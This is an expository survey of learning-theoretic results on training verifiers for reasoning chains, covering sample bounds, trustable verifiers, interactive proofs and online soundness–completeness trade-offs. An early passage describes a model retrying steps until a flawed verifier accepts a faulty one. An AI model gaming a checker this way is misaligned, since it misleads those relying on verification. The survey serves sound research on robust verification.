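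The learner can return any verifier in H that reproduces all the training labels. The bound for finite classes applies, so (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε labelled chains are enough. For the 20 axioms, with ε at 5% and δ at 1%, this is 370 chains. H could also be a collection of language models that act as verifiers. With the same ε and δ, 231 labelled chains are enough to find a good verifier among 1,000 models, if one of them never errs.

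For infinite classes of VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues adapt Joshi and colleagues' argument for generators, which counts behaviours on prefixes. At a fixed accuracy, order d·log T labelled chains are enough, even if Σ is infinite.

This guarantee holds only for chains from D. Suppose a language model writes a chain, the verifier rejects the third step, and the model replaces that step. The new chain no longer comes from D, because the model changed it in response to the verdict. In the axiom example, suppose axiom 7 is not legitimate but chains from D never use it. A verifier whose only mistake is permitting axiom 7 then has no error on D. A model that tries one axiom after another until something passes will eventually find axiom 7, and the verifier will approve it every time.

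Repeated attempts make the verifier more likely to accept a faulty chain at least once, even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem and the verifier accepts each faulty chain with probability 1%, independently. The probability that it accepts at least one is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

### Rejecting every faulty chain on most problems

Balcan and colleagues therefore define trustable verifiers, whose guarantee applies to a fraction of problems rather than a fraction of chains. For all but a fraction ε of the problems from a distribution D, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty chain, even one unlike any in the training data. A generator can then revise its chain any number of times on these problems without getting a faulty one accepted, but the remaining problems have no such guarantee.

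The training data comes from a gold-standard reasoner, which returns the set of correct chains for a given problem. One example is a program that solves logic problems with a fixed rule for choosing the next step, and so produces one chain per problem. The learner receives m problems from D, each with all its gold-standard chains. Each problem has at most k such chains, and Σ must be finite. The learned verifier must accept every gold-standard chain (completeness). It must also reject any other chain at the step where that chain departs from all the gold-standard ones, a requirement Balcan and colleagues call stepwise soundness.

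Since the gold-standard reasoner supplies only correct chains, the learner has to construct the faulty ones. It arranges the correct chains for a problem in a tree, with the problem at the root and shared beginnings merged. At each point where a chain could continue, the learner extends the path from the root with each step in Σ that no correct chain takes there. Each extended path is a negative example.

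Suppose that the possible steps are a, b and c, that chains have two steps, and that the correct chains are ab and ca.

| Path so far | Next steps labelled yes | Next steps labelled no |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | a, c | b |
| a | b | a, c |
| c | a | b, c |

The five negative examples are enough to exclude all seven faulty chains among the nine possible ones. Every faulty chain has a first wrong step, and a verifier that rejects that step rejects the whole chain, whatever comes later. The saving is much larger for longer chains. With 100 choices at each step and one correct chain of 50 steps, there are 10^100 possible chains but only 4,950 ways to take a first wrong step.

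The learner returns any verifier that is right on all these examples. Any failure on a problem shows up among the examples built from that problem, so each sampled problem has a probability greater than ε of ruling out a verifier that fails on more than a fraction ε of problems. The finite-class bound therefore holds with problems in place of chains, and for 1,000 verifiers it gives 231 problems.

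For infinite classes, each problem produces at most kT|Σ| labelled prefixes, and on the order of d·log(kT|Σ|) problems are enough for a fixed accuracy. With d = 10, k = 3, and both T and |Σ| equal to 1,000, each problem produces up to three million prefixes, and the class of errors has VC dimension at most 277, compared with 153 for simple verification with the same d and T.

Computation is a greater obstacle than the number of problems needed. If a step is a sentence of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, Σ has 10^250 members. The natural logarithm of this number is only 576, but no learner can list 10^250 negative examples. A learner would need another way to check whether a candidate verifier accepts any wrong step. Treating each token as a step reduces Σ to 100,000 members but makes the chains 50 times longer.

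### When a verifier can write the proof

Stepwise soundness is so strict that a verifier with this property can also generate proofs. When k = 1, we can start from the problem, run the verifier on each possible next step until it accepts one, append that step, and repeat. The verifier accepts only the gold-standard step at each point, so T rounds produce the whole correct chain with at most T·|Σ| calls. For the parity of 1 0 1 1 0, whose only correct chain is 1 1 0 1 1, ten calls are enough.

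Conversely, a generator that writes the gold-standard chain can be used to build a verifier. For k = 1 and small Σ, an efficient algorithm for either task therefore gives an efficient algorithm for the other. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, because computer scientists usually believe that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

This is because a stepwise sound verifier also rejects legitimate steps that do not lead to the solution. Balcan and colleagues define a weaker property, overall soundness, which only requires the verifier to reject every faulty chain by the time the chain is complete. Under this weaker requirement, checking a chain can be much easier than generating one.

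Their example is Unique-SAT, where the problem is a logical formula with exactly one satisfying assignment of true or false to its n variables, and each step sets one variable. Consider the formula (A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B), which holds only if A and B are both true. An overall sound verifier checks that no variable receives two values and that the complete assignment satisfies every clause, which is fast. But it can accept "A is false" as a first step and reject the assignment only after B has a value. Its approval of a step therefore doesn't show that the step leads to the solution, so searching step by step no longer works.

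A stepwise sound verifier would have to reject "A is false" immediately. If such a verifier were fast, at most 2n calls to it would be enough to solve any such formula quickly. Under the standard assumption that RP ≠ NP, the Valiant–Vazirani theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve all such formulas.

The equivalence also fails if Σ is large. Suppose a single step sets all n variables. Each chain then has only one step, so overall soundness and stepwise soundness are the same, and the check is still fast. But generating a solution by trial could require testing all 2^n possible steps, about 10^30 for 100 variables.

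### Many correct chains, one of them shown

For most tasks, nobody can supply every correct chain. For example, an author can present ten independent lemmas in 3.6 million different orders. The sample bound depends only on the logarithm of k, so such numbers hardly affect it, but someone would still have to write out all the chains.

In the most demanding setting of Balcan and colleagues, the gold-standard reasoner returns one random correct chain per problem, and each problem may have a very large number of correct chains. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the learned verifier must be overall sound and must accept a random correct chain with probability at least 1 − η.

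All the training examples are correct chains, so they cannot show that a verifier accepts too much. If H contains a verifier that accepts everything, that verifier fits any such data. The learner of Balcan and colleagues therefore keeps all verifiers in H that accept every training chain, and accepts a new chain only if all of them do. Since h* is always among the verifiers kept, the learner never accepts a chain that h* would reject, whatever the problem.

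However, the unanimity rule may reject many correct chains. One remaining verifier that wrongly rejects 0.1% of correct chains does little harm, but if 1,000 remaining verifiers each reject a different 0.1%, the rule rejects every correct chain. The proof therefore has to account for sets of verifiers.

1. Each subset of H defines a joint verifier that accepts a chain only if every member of the subset accepts it. There are at most 2^|H| joint verifiers, and the learner returns one of them.
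2. A joint verifier that rejects a random correct chain with probability at least p accepts all m training chains with probability at most e^(−pm).
3. By the union bound, the probability that any such joint verifier accepts all m chains is at most 2^|H| · e^(−pm). This is at most δ once m ≥ (|H|·log 2 + log(1/δ))/p.
4. If the learned verifier rejected more than a fraction η of the correct chains on more than a fraction ε of the problems, it would reject a random correct chain with probability above ηε. Setting p = ηε therefore gives the required guarantee.

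The union bound now covers 2^|H| functions, so the number of examples grows linearly with |H| instead of logarithmically. For 1,000 verifiers, with η at 10%, ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 140,000 chains.

Balcan and colleagues prove that some classes require a number of examples proportional to |H|. Their construction has a single problem, whose possible chains they divide into |H| blocks. Verifier i rejects the chains in block i and accepts all others. The true verifier is chosen at random, and the chains in its block are faulty. Each training chain is correct, so it eliminates at most one verifier, the one that rejects it.

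Suppose chains have ten binary steps and each of the 1,024 possible chains forms its own block. After 256 examples, at least 768 chains remain unseen, and one of them is faulty. A verifier that accepts half of the correct chains must accept about 256 of these unseen chains. The faulty chain is among them with probability about one third. This argument applies to every learner. If the learner must return a member of H, soundness alone requires a number of examples proportional to |H|, because only the true verifier is sound.

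In this construction, a single faulty chain with its label would identify the true verifier, so the high sample complexity comes from the lack of negative examples. The soundness standard is also very strict, since accepting one faulty chain out of 1,024 counts as failure. That chain would be dangerous if a generator searched for chains that pass, but would rarely matter otherwise. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether other assumptions or interaction could avoid the linear sample complexity.

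Learning a generator from the same kind of data is easier than learning a verifier, because a generator only needs to produce one good answer to each question, while a verifier has to judge whatever answer it receives. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies how to learn a generator for questions with many correct answers, assuming that the unknown function that scores answers belongs to a known class.

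### Classes closed under intersection

The number of chains needed no longer grows linearly with |H| if H is finite and closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, the verifier that accepts exactly what both accept is also in H. The learner's verifier, which accepts only by unanimity, is then in H. The union bound therefore covers |H| functions instead of 2^|H|, and (log|H| + log(1/δ))/(ηε) chains are enough. For infinite classes with the corresponding property, Balcan and colleagues obtain a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/(ηε), which does not depend on T.

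The verifiers for the 20 axioms form such a class, because the axioms that any two of them both permit also define a verifier in the class. The learner permits every axiom that appears in at least one training chain. The number of chains it needs scales with 20 instead of one million. With η at 10%, ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the bound is 3,694 chains, while the general formula would give about 145 million.

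In this class, a cautious verifier rejects any axiom absent from the correct chains in its training set. It seldom rejects a correct chain as a result, because an axiom that does not appear in thousands of correct chains is rare in correct chains. It also rejects the illegitimate axiom 7, which a simple verifier could wrongly permit, because that axiom never appears in a correct chain.

Balcan and colleagues also describe puzzles in which a chain is a path through a graph. Each node is a state of the puzzle, and a verifier corresponds to a set of legal moves. In one, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river. There are 16 ways to distribute the four between the two banks, which makes 120 pairs of states. The class therefore has 2^120 verifiers, but it is closed under intersection, so about 17,600 examples are enough at the same settings.

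Many other classes are not closed under intersection. For example, two linear thresholds can jointly accept a region with a corner, which no single linear threshold can describe. A collection of 1,000 language models is generally not closed either. Adding all the joint verifiers would close the class, but it might then have 2^1000 members, and the logarithm of that number is again on the order of 1,000.

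The table compares the three goals and omits the dependence on ε, δ and η. The last column sets ε = 5%, δ = 1% and, where it applies, η = 10%.

| Goal | Training data | Finite class | VC dimension d | Examples for 1,000 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label new chains from the same source | Chains with their first faulty step | log\|H\| | d · log T | 231 chains |
| Accept all gold-standard chains and reject all others on most problems | Problems with all their gold-standard chains, at most k each | log\|H\| | d · log(kT\|Σ\|) | 231 problems |
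| Accept most correct chains and no faulty ones on most problems | Problems with one random correct chain each | \|H\|; log\|H\| if closed under intersection | d if closed under intersection | About 140,000 chains |

### What counts as correct

In all three settings, a chain is correct if it agrees with a reference, either the verifier h* or the gold-standard reasoner. The reference may exclude valid proofs. Suppose the only gold-standard proof that √2 is irrational shows that the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms would both be even. A stepwise sound verifier must reject a proof based on unique prime factorisation at the first step that differs. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their definition also has no separate test of whether a chain completes the proof, so the learned verifier is only as good as its reference at judging completeness.

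*Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies an online version of verifier learning, states another assumption of this framework, that each step can be judged from the problem and the preceding steps alone. The relevant context can be long, but the verifier does not use outside sources or later steps.

The results also assume that H contains a perfect verifier. For simple verification, and for trustable verification with all gold-standard chains available, Balcan and colleagues prove bounds without this assumption. On the order of (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to find a verifier with error at most ε above that of the best one in H. With the constants from their proof, simple verification with the 20 axioms requires about 15,300 chains instead of 370. The guarantee is also weaker. If the best trustable verifier in H fails on 10% of problems, the learned one may fail on 15%, and on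 those problems a generator may be able to get faulty chains accepted.

The unanimity rule is especially sensitive to mistakes in the data. If an annotator includes one faulty chain among the correct ones, the learner discards h*, and the proof of soundness no longer applies. In the axiom example, a single training chain that uses axiom 7 makes the learner permit axiom 7 from then on.

None of these guarantees applies if the distribution of problems changes. A trustable verifier can handle unfamiliar chains, but it may fail on most problems of a kind that was rare in training.

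### Very long chains

Balcan and colleagues left open whether verifiers can be learned for arbitrarily long chains. The first-fault label of a chain with T steps can take T + 1 values, so chains of unlimited length allow infinitely many labels. Their bounds for finite classes do not depend on T, but two of their bounds for infinite classes contain log T.

For simple verification, Li's theorem on generators removes this factor. The theorem applies even if the generator reads context it did not write, and it allows any stopping rule under which the generator always stops. Here, the context is the problem and the finished chain, and the generator writes the verifier's verdicts one after another, stopping at the first no or at the end of the chain. These verdicts contain the same information as the first-fault label, so order (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled chains are enough for any chain length.

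The bagging method of Altabaa and colleagues achieves the same rate in this setting with a simpler learner. Someone still has to find the first fault in every training chain, which takes more work as chains get longer.

Trustable verification with one gold-standard chain per problem is equivalent to generation. Each candidate verifier can be converted into a generator that writes the first step the verifier accepts. The results on generators then give a similarly improved bound, of order d·log|Σ| at a fixed accuracy, which does not depend on T. When a problem has several gold-standard chains, this conversion loses information because a generator writes only one of them. Balcan and colleagues' bound for that case still contains log T.

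Some infinite classes also avoid the factor, because their verifiers can behave in only finitely many ways. Balcan and colleagues consider verifiers that apply a linear threshold to the problem and the last d − 1 steps. If there are finitely many possible steps and problems, on the order of d²·log|Σ| problems are enough for chains of any length.

### Training a prover for a given verifier

Research on interactive proofs assumes that a verifier already exists. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover tries to convince a resource-limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier must accept true claims from an honest prover and reject false claims with high probability, whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses.

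*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to the results of learning. Suppose a company claims to have trained an accurate classifier, and a client with little data wants to check the claim. If the class contains a perfect function, the client can test the classifier on fresh examples. The same test works for a simple verifier of reasoning chains. If the verifier's error is above 5%, the probability that it labels all 90 fresh chains correctly is below 1%, however large the class it came from. Learning such a verifier, however, takes more examples as d grows.

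When no function in the class is perfect, the client also has to know whether another function in the class would do much better. A prover can sometimes supply evidence that none would. For thresholds on a line, it can point to a group of numbers with label 1 and an equally probable group of larger numbers with label 0. A threshold that labels any number in the lower group 1 also labels every larger number 1, so every threshold gets at least one whole group wrong. Its error rate is therefore at least the probability of one group. The client needs only a few samples to check the two probabilities.

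Goldwasser and colleagues extend this method to a class of combined thresholds. Learning this class takes order d examples, but with a prover's help the client needs only about √d. They also construct a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train the prover to produce answers together with proofs that a verification algorithm accepts. People have written this algorithm and proved it sound. The test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A proof consists of two integers, one to multiply each number by, such that the products add up to the divisor. For 30 and 12 the divisor is 6, and the integers 1 and −2 are a proof because 1 · 30 − 2 · 12 = 6. No such proof exists for 3, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 12 is divisible by 6.

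A transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained only on answers, was correct on 99.8% of test inputs but gave no proofs. Amit and colleagues then compared three ways of training such a model to prove its answers.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
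| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division. As with generators that learn from full chains, showing the steps helped considerably. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps than the training data showed, so they had learned more than how to copy the algorithm up to that number of steps. Reinforcement learning was slow. One run took four million iterations to raise the share of proved answers from 40% to 79.3%, while training with intermediate steps reached 96% in 100,000 iterations.

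In this approach, soundness is a property of the verification algorithm, so it holds for every input and every prover. Only the model's ability to find proofs depends on the distribution of inputs. If the algorithm accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, and a model gets its answers accepted with probability β, the model is correct with probability at least β − s. A trustable verifier gives a comparable guarantee under weaker assumptions. If it is sound on all but a fraction ε of problems and accepts a generator's chain with probability β, the chain is correct with probability at least β − ε. Here, "correct" means that the chain agrees with the gold standard.

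*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that both lines of work depend on hand-crafted verifiers. These verifiers require a precise specification of the task. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task. Balcan and colleagues see their work as complementary, since a verifier learned from data could replace the hand-crafted one when the reasoning is in ordinary language.

Another approach is to train the prover and verifier together. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), the verifier tries to find the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, while the prover argues for a particular answer whether or not it is true. The paper proves that the game has dysfunctional solutions if the prover chooses its strategy first, but desirable ones if the verifier chooses first or both choose at the same time.

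## Learning a verifier while the generator reacts to it

A verifier trained on a fixed sample keeps any flaws it has, such as wrongly permitting axiom 7 in the example with 20 axioms. If an expert corrects the verifier after each mistake, a language model can exploit such a flaw only once. The goal is then to limit the total number of mistakes, whatever chains the model writes.

Balcan, Blum, Fragkia, Li and Sharma study this setting in *Verify to Amplify*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* and was retitled in a revision. The paper adapts the game behind the Littlestone dimension to verifiers. Each round has three parts.

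1. A problem arrives with a chain of T steps. The chain can come from anywhere, including a generator that has seen all earlier verdicts.
2. The verifier names the first faulty step or declares the chain free of faults.
3. An expert reveals the correct verdict, and the learner updates the verifier.

Suppose the first fault is at step 4. If the verifier flags step 6, or finds no fault, it has accepted a faulty step, which is a soundness mistake. If it flags step 2, it has rejected a correct step, which is a completeness mistake. A generator can often try again after a completeness mistake, but after a soundness mistake it may build the rest of its chain on an error.

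As before, the learner searches a class H of candidate verifiers, and one of them, h*, always agrees with the expert. The bounds hold for every sequence of chains, so they involve no distribution and no probability of failure.

### Majority vote and unanimity

If H is finite, the learner can keep the set V of all verifiers in H that fit the expert's verdicts so far. It reads each new chain step by step, accepts a step if more than half of V accepts it, and reports the first step it rejects. Every mistake the learner makes removes at least half of V.

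- After a soundness mistake, the learner knows that more than half of V accepted a faulty step, and it discards all of these verifiers.
- After a completeness mistake, it knows that at least half of V rejected a correct step, and it discards those.

Since h* always stays in V, the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With a million verifiers, that is at most 19 mistakes, however long the chains are. *Verify to Amplify* also shows that for some classes, even a learner that randomizes its verdicts can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to log|H|.

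Majority vote doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so all 19 could be soundness mistakes. Any verifier in V could be h*, so a learner that must never accept a faulty step has to return to the unanimity rule and accept a step only if every verifier in V accepts it. This learner makes only completeness mistakes, and each one removes at least one verifier from V, so it makes at most |H| − 1 of them.

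Some classes require that many mistakes. One example has n different one-step chains and n verifiers, where verifier i rejects only chain i. The adversary shows chain 1. Verifier 1 could be h*, so a learner that allows no soundness mistakes has to reject the chain. The expert then says the chain is correct, which rules out only verifier 1. The adversary continues with chain 2, and so on, until one verifier remains and the learner has made n − 1 mistakes. Balcan and colleagues found similar linear growth when learning sound verifiers from random samples.

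In this class, a learner allowed one soundness mistake need not make any other mistake. It accepts every chain until the expert corrects it. Since h* rejects only the chain that the learner wrongly accepted, this mistake identifies h*.

### A budget for soundness mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* therefore allows the learner at most k soundness mistakes. Within that limit, the learner tries to minimise the total number of mistakes of both kinds.

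Earlier work studied learners that can answer "I don't know" instead of risking a wrong prediction. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) compares the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of an n-floor building from which a dropped egg survives. With one egg, a person has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, they can skip floors until the first egg breaks, and about √(2n) drops are enough.

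For verifiers, a soundness mistake corresponds to a broken egg. Suppose the budget is one and H has n verifiers. The learner accepts a step if fewer than √n of the remaining verifiers reject it, and rejects it otherwise.

- Each wrong rejection removes at least √n verifiers, so there can be at most √n of these.
- A wrong acceptance uses up the budget but leaves fewer than √n verifiers. The learner then switches to unanimity, which makes fewer than √n further mistakes.

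The total is at most about 2√n, or 2,000 for a million verifiers. Sayedi and colleagues showed that adjusting the threshold as verifiers drop out improves the corresponding bound for "I don't know" answers to about √(2n), or about 1,414.

### Mistake trees with two kinds of edges

These bounds depend only on the size of the class. To find the exact number for a given class, *Verify to Amplify* describes the adversary's strategy as a tree. Each internal node holds a problem and a partial chain whose last step the learner has to judge. Two edges leave the node, one for each possible true verdict.

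The adversary always announces the opposite of what the learner says. The path therefore follows a "no" edge when the learner accepts a faulty step (a soundness mistake) and a "yes" edge when it rejects a correct step (a completeness mistake). H shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some verifier in H gives exactly the verdicts on that path. The adversary's announcements are then always consistent with some verifier in H.

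For four verifiers that each reject one of four chains, a small tree checks chains 1, 2 and 3 in order and stops at the first rejection.

| True verdicts along the path | Verifier that fits | Soundness mistakes | Completeness mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1: no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain 1: yes; chain 2: no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chains 1 and 2: yes; chain 3: no | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chains 1, 2 and 3: yes | 4 | 0 | 3 |

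With a budget of zero, a learner must follow the path in the last row and make three mistakes. With a budget of one, it can accept chain 1 and finish after one mistake.

A tree is (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k "no" edges has at least m edges in total. The tree in the table is (0, 3)-difficult and (1, 1)-difficult. The soundness-completeness dimension of H at budget k is the largest m for which H shatters some (k, m)-difficult tree. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) had already introduced a similar measure for learners that can abstain.

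There is also a class of four verifiers for which a larger budget does not help. Suppose it is unclear whether axioms A and B are legitimate, and H contains one verifier for each possible set of permitted axioms. A tree that tests A and then B has four paths, all of length 2, so the adversary can force two mistakes at any budget. Unanimity makes at most two mistakes, because each one reveals a permitted axiom.

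### How the dimension determines the verdict

The main theorem is that the dimension equals the optimal number of mistakes. If H has dimension m at budget k, some learner makes at most k soundness mistakes and at most m mistakes overall. No deterministic learner that keeps to the same budget can guarantee fewer than m mistakes overall.

For the lower bound, the adversary walks down a (k, m)-difficult tree. The learner stays within its budget, so the path has at most k "no" edges. Such a path has at least m edges, and the learner makes a mistake at each one.

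When the verifiers in V agree about a step, the optimal learner gives their answer. When they disagree, it uses the dimension to decide between yes and no, as follows.

1. If no budget remains, say no.
2. Otherwise, let a be the dimension, at budget k, of the verifiers in V that accept the step. These remain if the learner says no and is wrong.
3. Let b be the dimension, at budget k − 1, of the verifiers in V that reject the step. These remain if the learner says yes and is wrong.
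4. Say no if a ≤ b, and yes otherwise.

The learner thus chooses the answer that, if wrong, would leave the easier problem. In the class of four verifiers with a budget of one, chain 1 gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the learner accepts it.

Every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. If V has dimension m and both a and b were at least m, the adversary could join the two corresponding trees under a new root for the current step. This would give a (k, m + 1)-difficult tree, which contradicts the definition of m. So the smaller of a and b is at most m − 1, and the learner chooses its answer so that a mistake leads to the smaller one. With no budget left, the same argument applies to a alone, since the learner can only err by saying no.

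### What each allowed soundness mistake gains

For a finite class, counting the leaves of the tree gives an upper bound on the dimension. Any two paths split at some node and have opposite verdicts there, so no verifier can fit both. Each leaf therefore requires a different verifier.

In a (k, m)-difficult tree, the branch below the root's "yes" edge must be (k, m − 1)-difficult. The branch below the "no" edge must be (k − 1, m − 1)-difficult, because that edge uses up one soundness mistake. Adding the leaves of the two branches gives the same recursion as Pascal's triangle, so the tree has at least C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) leaves, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. The dimension is at most the largest m for which this sum does not exceed |H|.

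At k = 0 the sum is 1 + m, which gives the bound |H| − 1 again. At k = 1 it is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2. For a million verifiers, the bound at k = 1 is therefore 1,413, since m = 1,413 gives 998,992 and m = 1,414 gives 1,000,406.

| Allowed soundness mistakes | Most mistakes in total, for a million verifiers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 13 or more | 19 |

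Allowing one soundness mistake lowers the worst case by more than 99.8%, but allowing more soon brings only small further reductions. For a fixed number k of allowed soundness mistakes, the bound grows like |H|^(1/(k+1)).

Threshold verifiers attain every number in the table. Suppose each verifier accepts rounding errors up to some limit, and there are a million possible limits. The adversary can take any binary tree with at most a million leaves and assign the limits to the leaves in order. At each node, it asks about an error size that separates the limits on one side from those on the other. With a budget of zero, it shows errors of one unit, two units, three units and so on. The learner has to reject each one, and each time the expert says the step was fine.

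This class is closed under intersection, since two limits together accept exactly what the smaller one accepts. With random samples, closure makes perfect soundness achievable from few examples. It doesn't here, because the adversary chooses the order of the examples. *Verify to Amplify* describes the trade-off for intersection-closed classes as flat, meaning that a larger budget never reduces the total. The thresholds are a counterexample, so closure under intersection doesn't guarantee a flat trade-off.

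### River crossings and other classes

In the river-crossing puzzle, a learner can avoid all soundness mistakes while making far fewer completeness mistakes than the general bound allows. The version with the fox, the chicken and the corn has 120 possible moves and 2^120 verifiers, so the general bound for a learner that makes no soundness mistakes would be 2^120 − 1 completeness mistakes.

The learner in *Verify to Amplify* keeps a list of moves that it knows to be legal, starting with any that the problem states. In each chain, it flags the first move that is not on the list. If the expert says that this move was legal, the learner adds it. It never accepts an illegal move, and every mistake adds a legal one to the list. The real puzzle has only ten legal moves, counting a move and its reverse as one, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. Even if all 120 moves were legal, it would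 make at most 120 mistakes, which is log₂|H|.

This works because whether one move is legal doesn't depend on which other moves are legal. Each correction rules out the half of the remaining verifiers that forbid the move. In the class where each verifier rejects a single chain, a correction rules out only one verifier.

Other classes have sharp jumps. Suppose a step can come from a small group of 100 steps, of which 30 are faulty, or from a large group of a million steps, of which one is faulty. H contains a verifier for every way of choosing these 31 faulty steps. From a general formula in *Verify to Amplify*, the optimal totals are:

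- 1,000,069 mistakes with a budget of 0
- 71 mistakes with any budget from 1 to 30
- 31 mistakes with a budget of 31 or more.

If the learner is allowed one soundness mistake, it rejects unfamiliar steps from the small group, making up to 70 completeness mistakes, and accepts unfamiliar steps from the large group, making at most one soundness mistake. Raising the limit to 30 doesn't help, because the learner needs a limit of 31 to accept every unfamiliar step.

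When each stage of a process is checked separately, each soundness mistake allowed can also reduce the total number of mistakes by the same amount. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and each stage has 100 possible steps, one of them faulty. A verifier that must make no soundness mistakes can then make up to 990 mistakes in total. Each of the first ten soundness mistakes allowed lowers that total by 98.

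For some infinite classes, no finite number of mistakes is enough if the budget for soundness mistakes is too small. Suppose the verifier has to learn a hidden direction v in a plane, and the adversary can ask whether v lies off a given line through the origin. A learner with no budget must say no whenever v might lie on that line. The expert says yes, the adversary chooses another line, and this can go on forever. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can say yes each time. If it is wrong, it learns which line contains v, and that is all it needs to know.

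*Verify to Amplify* proves a general version for d dimensions. With d = 10, a budget of eight soundness mistakes still allows an unlimited total number of mistakes, but a budget of nine limits the total to nine.

Nine is also the Littlestone dimension of that class. For any class with finite Littlestone dimension L, the new dimension never falls below L, and it equals L once the budget reaches L. The standard learner for the original game makes at most L mistakes of any kind, so it stays within any budget of L or more. Linear threshold verifiers have a finite Littlestone dimension, of order R²/γ², if every input has length at most R and lies at least a margin γ from the boundary.

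### From one more step to the whole chain

The trees and the algorithm deal with one step at a time, whereas the verifier in the original game judges a whole chain. In the single-step task, the learner sees a partial chain whose earlier steps are all correct, accepts or rejects the last step, and then finds out whether that step was correct. *Verify to Amplify* shows that the two tasks allow the same numbers of soundness and completeness mistakes.

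A verifier for single steps can check a whole chain by running on each step in turn and stopping at the first step it rejects. If it rejects a correct step or accepts the first faulty one, the learner gives it the correct label for that step. Every mistake on a chain therefore becomes one mistake of the same kind on a single step.

This conversion discards some information. If the verifier flags step 2 but the first fault is at step 5, the single-step verifier learns only that step 2 was correct, not where the first fault was. This might suggest that a learner designed for whole chains could do better.

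The conversion in the other direction shows that it cannot, provided there is a step F that every verifier in H rejects after any correct beginning. F could be an obvious contradiction. To judge the last step of a partial chain with ℓ steps, the learner fills the remaining positions with copies of F and runs the whole-chain verifier.

| Last step of the partial chain | First fault in the padded chain | Correct answer |
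|---|---|---|
| Faulty | ℓ | No |
| Correct, with ℓ < T | ℓ + 1 | Yes |
| Correct, with ℓ = T | None | Yes |

The learner outputs yes if the whole-chain verifier locates a fault after step ℓ or finds none. Once the learner is told whether the last step was correct, it can compute the correct verdict for the padded chain and give it to the whole-chain verifier. A wrong yes means the whole-chain verifier located the fault too late, and a wrong no means it located the fault too early, so the two kinds of mistake again correspond.

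Only the lower bound for whole chains needs the step F, and the learner's guarantee holds without it. Neither conversion adds mistakes as chains get longer, so the bounds in terms of the dimension contain no factor of T.

### Unequal costs

A fixed budget suits a learner that can tolerate a few soundness mistakes but no more. In other applications, it may be easier to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. *Verify to Amplify* therefore also considers a penalty of s for each soundness mistake and c for each completeness mistake, and minimises the total penalty.

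In the corresponding tree, each "no" edge has weight s and each "yes" edge has weight c. The weighted dimension W(H) is the largest w (strictly, the supremum) such that H shatters a tree in which every path has total weight at least w. It equals the lowest total loss that a deterministic learner can guarantee. If s = c = 1, W(H) is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

When the verifiers in V disagree about a step, the optimal learner gives the answer with the smaller total possible loss if that answer is wrong. Wrongly rejecting the step adds a loss of c now and at most W of the set of verifiers that accept it later. Wrongly accepting the step adds a loss of s now and at most W of the set of verifiers that reject it later.

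Suppose each of n verifiers rejects a different chain, and let s and c be the weights of a soundness mistake and a completeness mistake. The weighted dimension is then the smaller of s and (n − 1)c. The learner should either accept every chain until it makes its one soundness mistake, or reject every unfamiliar chain. With a million verifiers, rejecting is better only if a soundness mistake has more than 999,999 times the weight of a completeness mistake.

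In the class with a small and a large group of steps, the learner should accept unfamiliar steps from both groups if the penalty for a soundness mistake is less than 7/3 times the penalty for a completeness mistake. Above that ratio, it should reject unfamiliar steps from the small group, and above 999,999 it should reject them from both. At a ratio of 10, the optimal worst-case penalty is 70 + 10 = 80.

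For finite classes, the leaf-counting argument still works if we add up the weights of the edges instead of counting them. Suppose H has a million verifiers, and soundness and completeness mistakes have weights s = 100 and c = 1. Majority vote makes at most 19 mistakes, but their total weight could be 1,900 if they are all soundness mistakes. A learner limited to three soundness mistakes makes at most 70 mistakes overall, so its total weight is at most 3 · 100 + 67 = 367. The leaf-counting argument shows that the optimal weighted learner's total is at most 352. In general, if s = dc, the optimal total is at most of order c · (d/log d) · log|H|.

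The weighted dimension can be finite even when no learner can achieve perfect soundness with finitely many mistakes. For a hidden direction v in d dimensions, it is d − 1 times the larger of the two mistake weights, provided both are positive. The learner risks a soundness mistake whenever making that mistake would reduce the number of dimensions in which v can lie.

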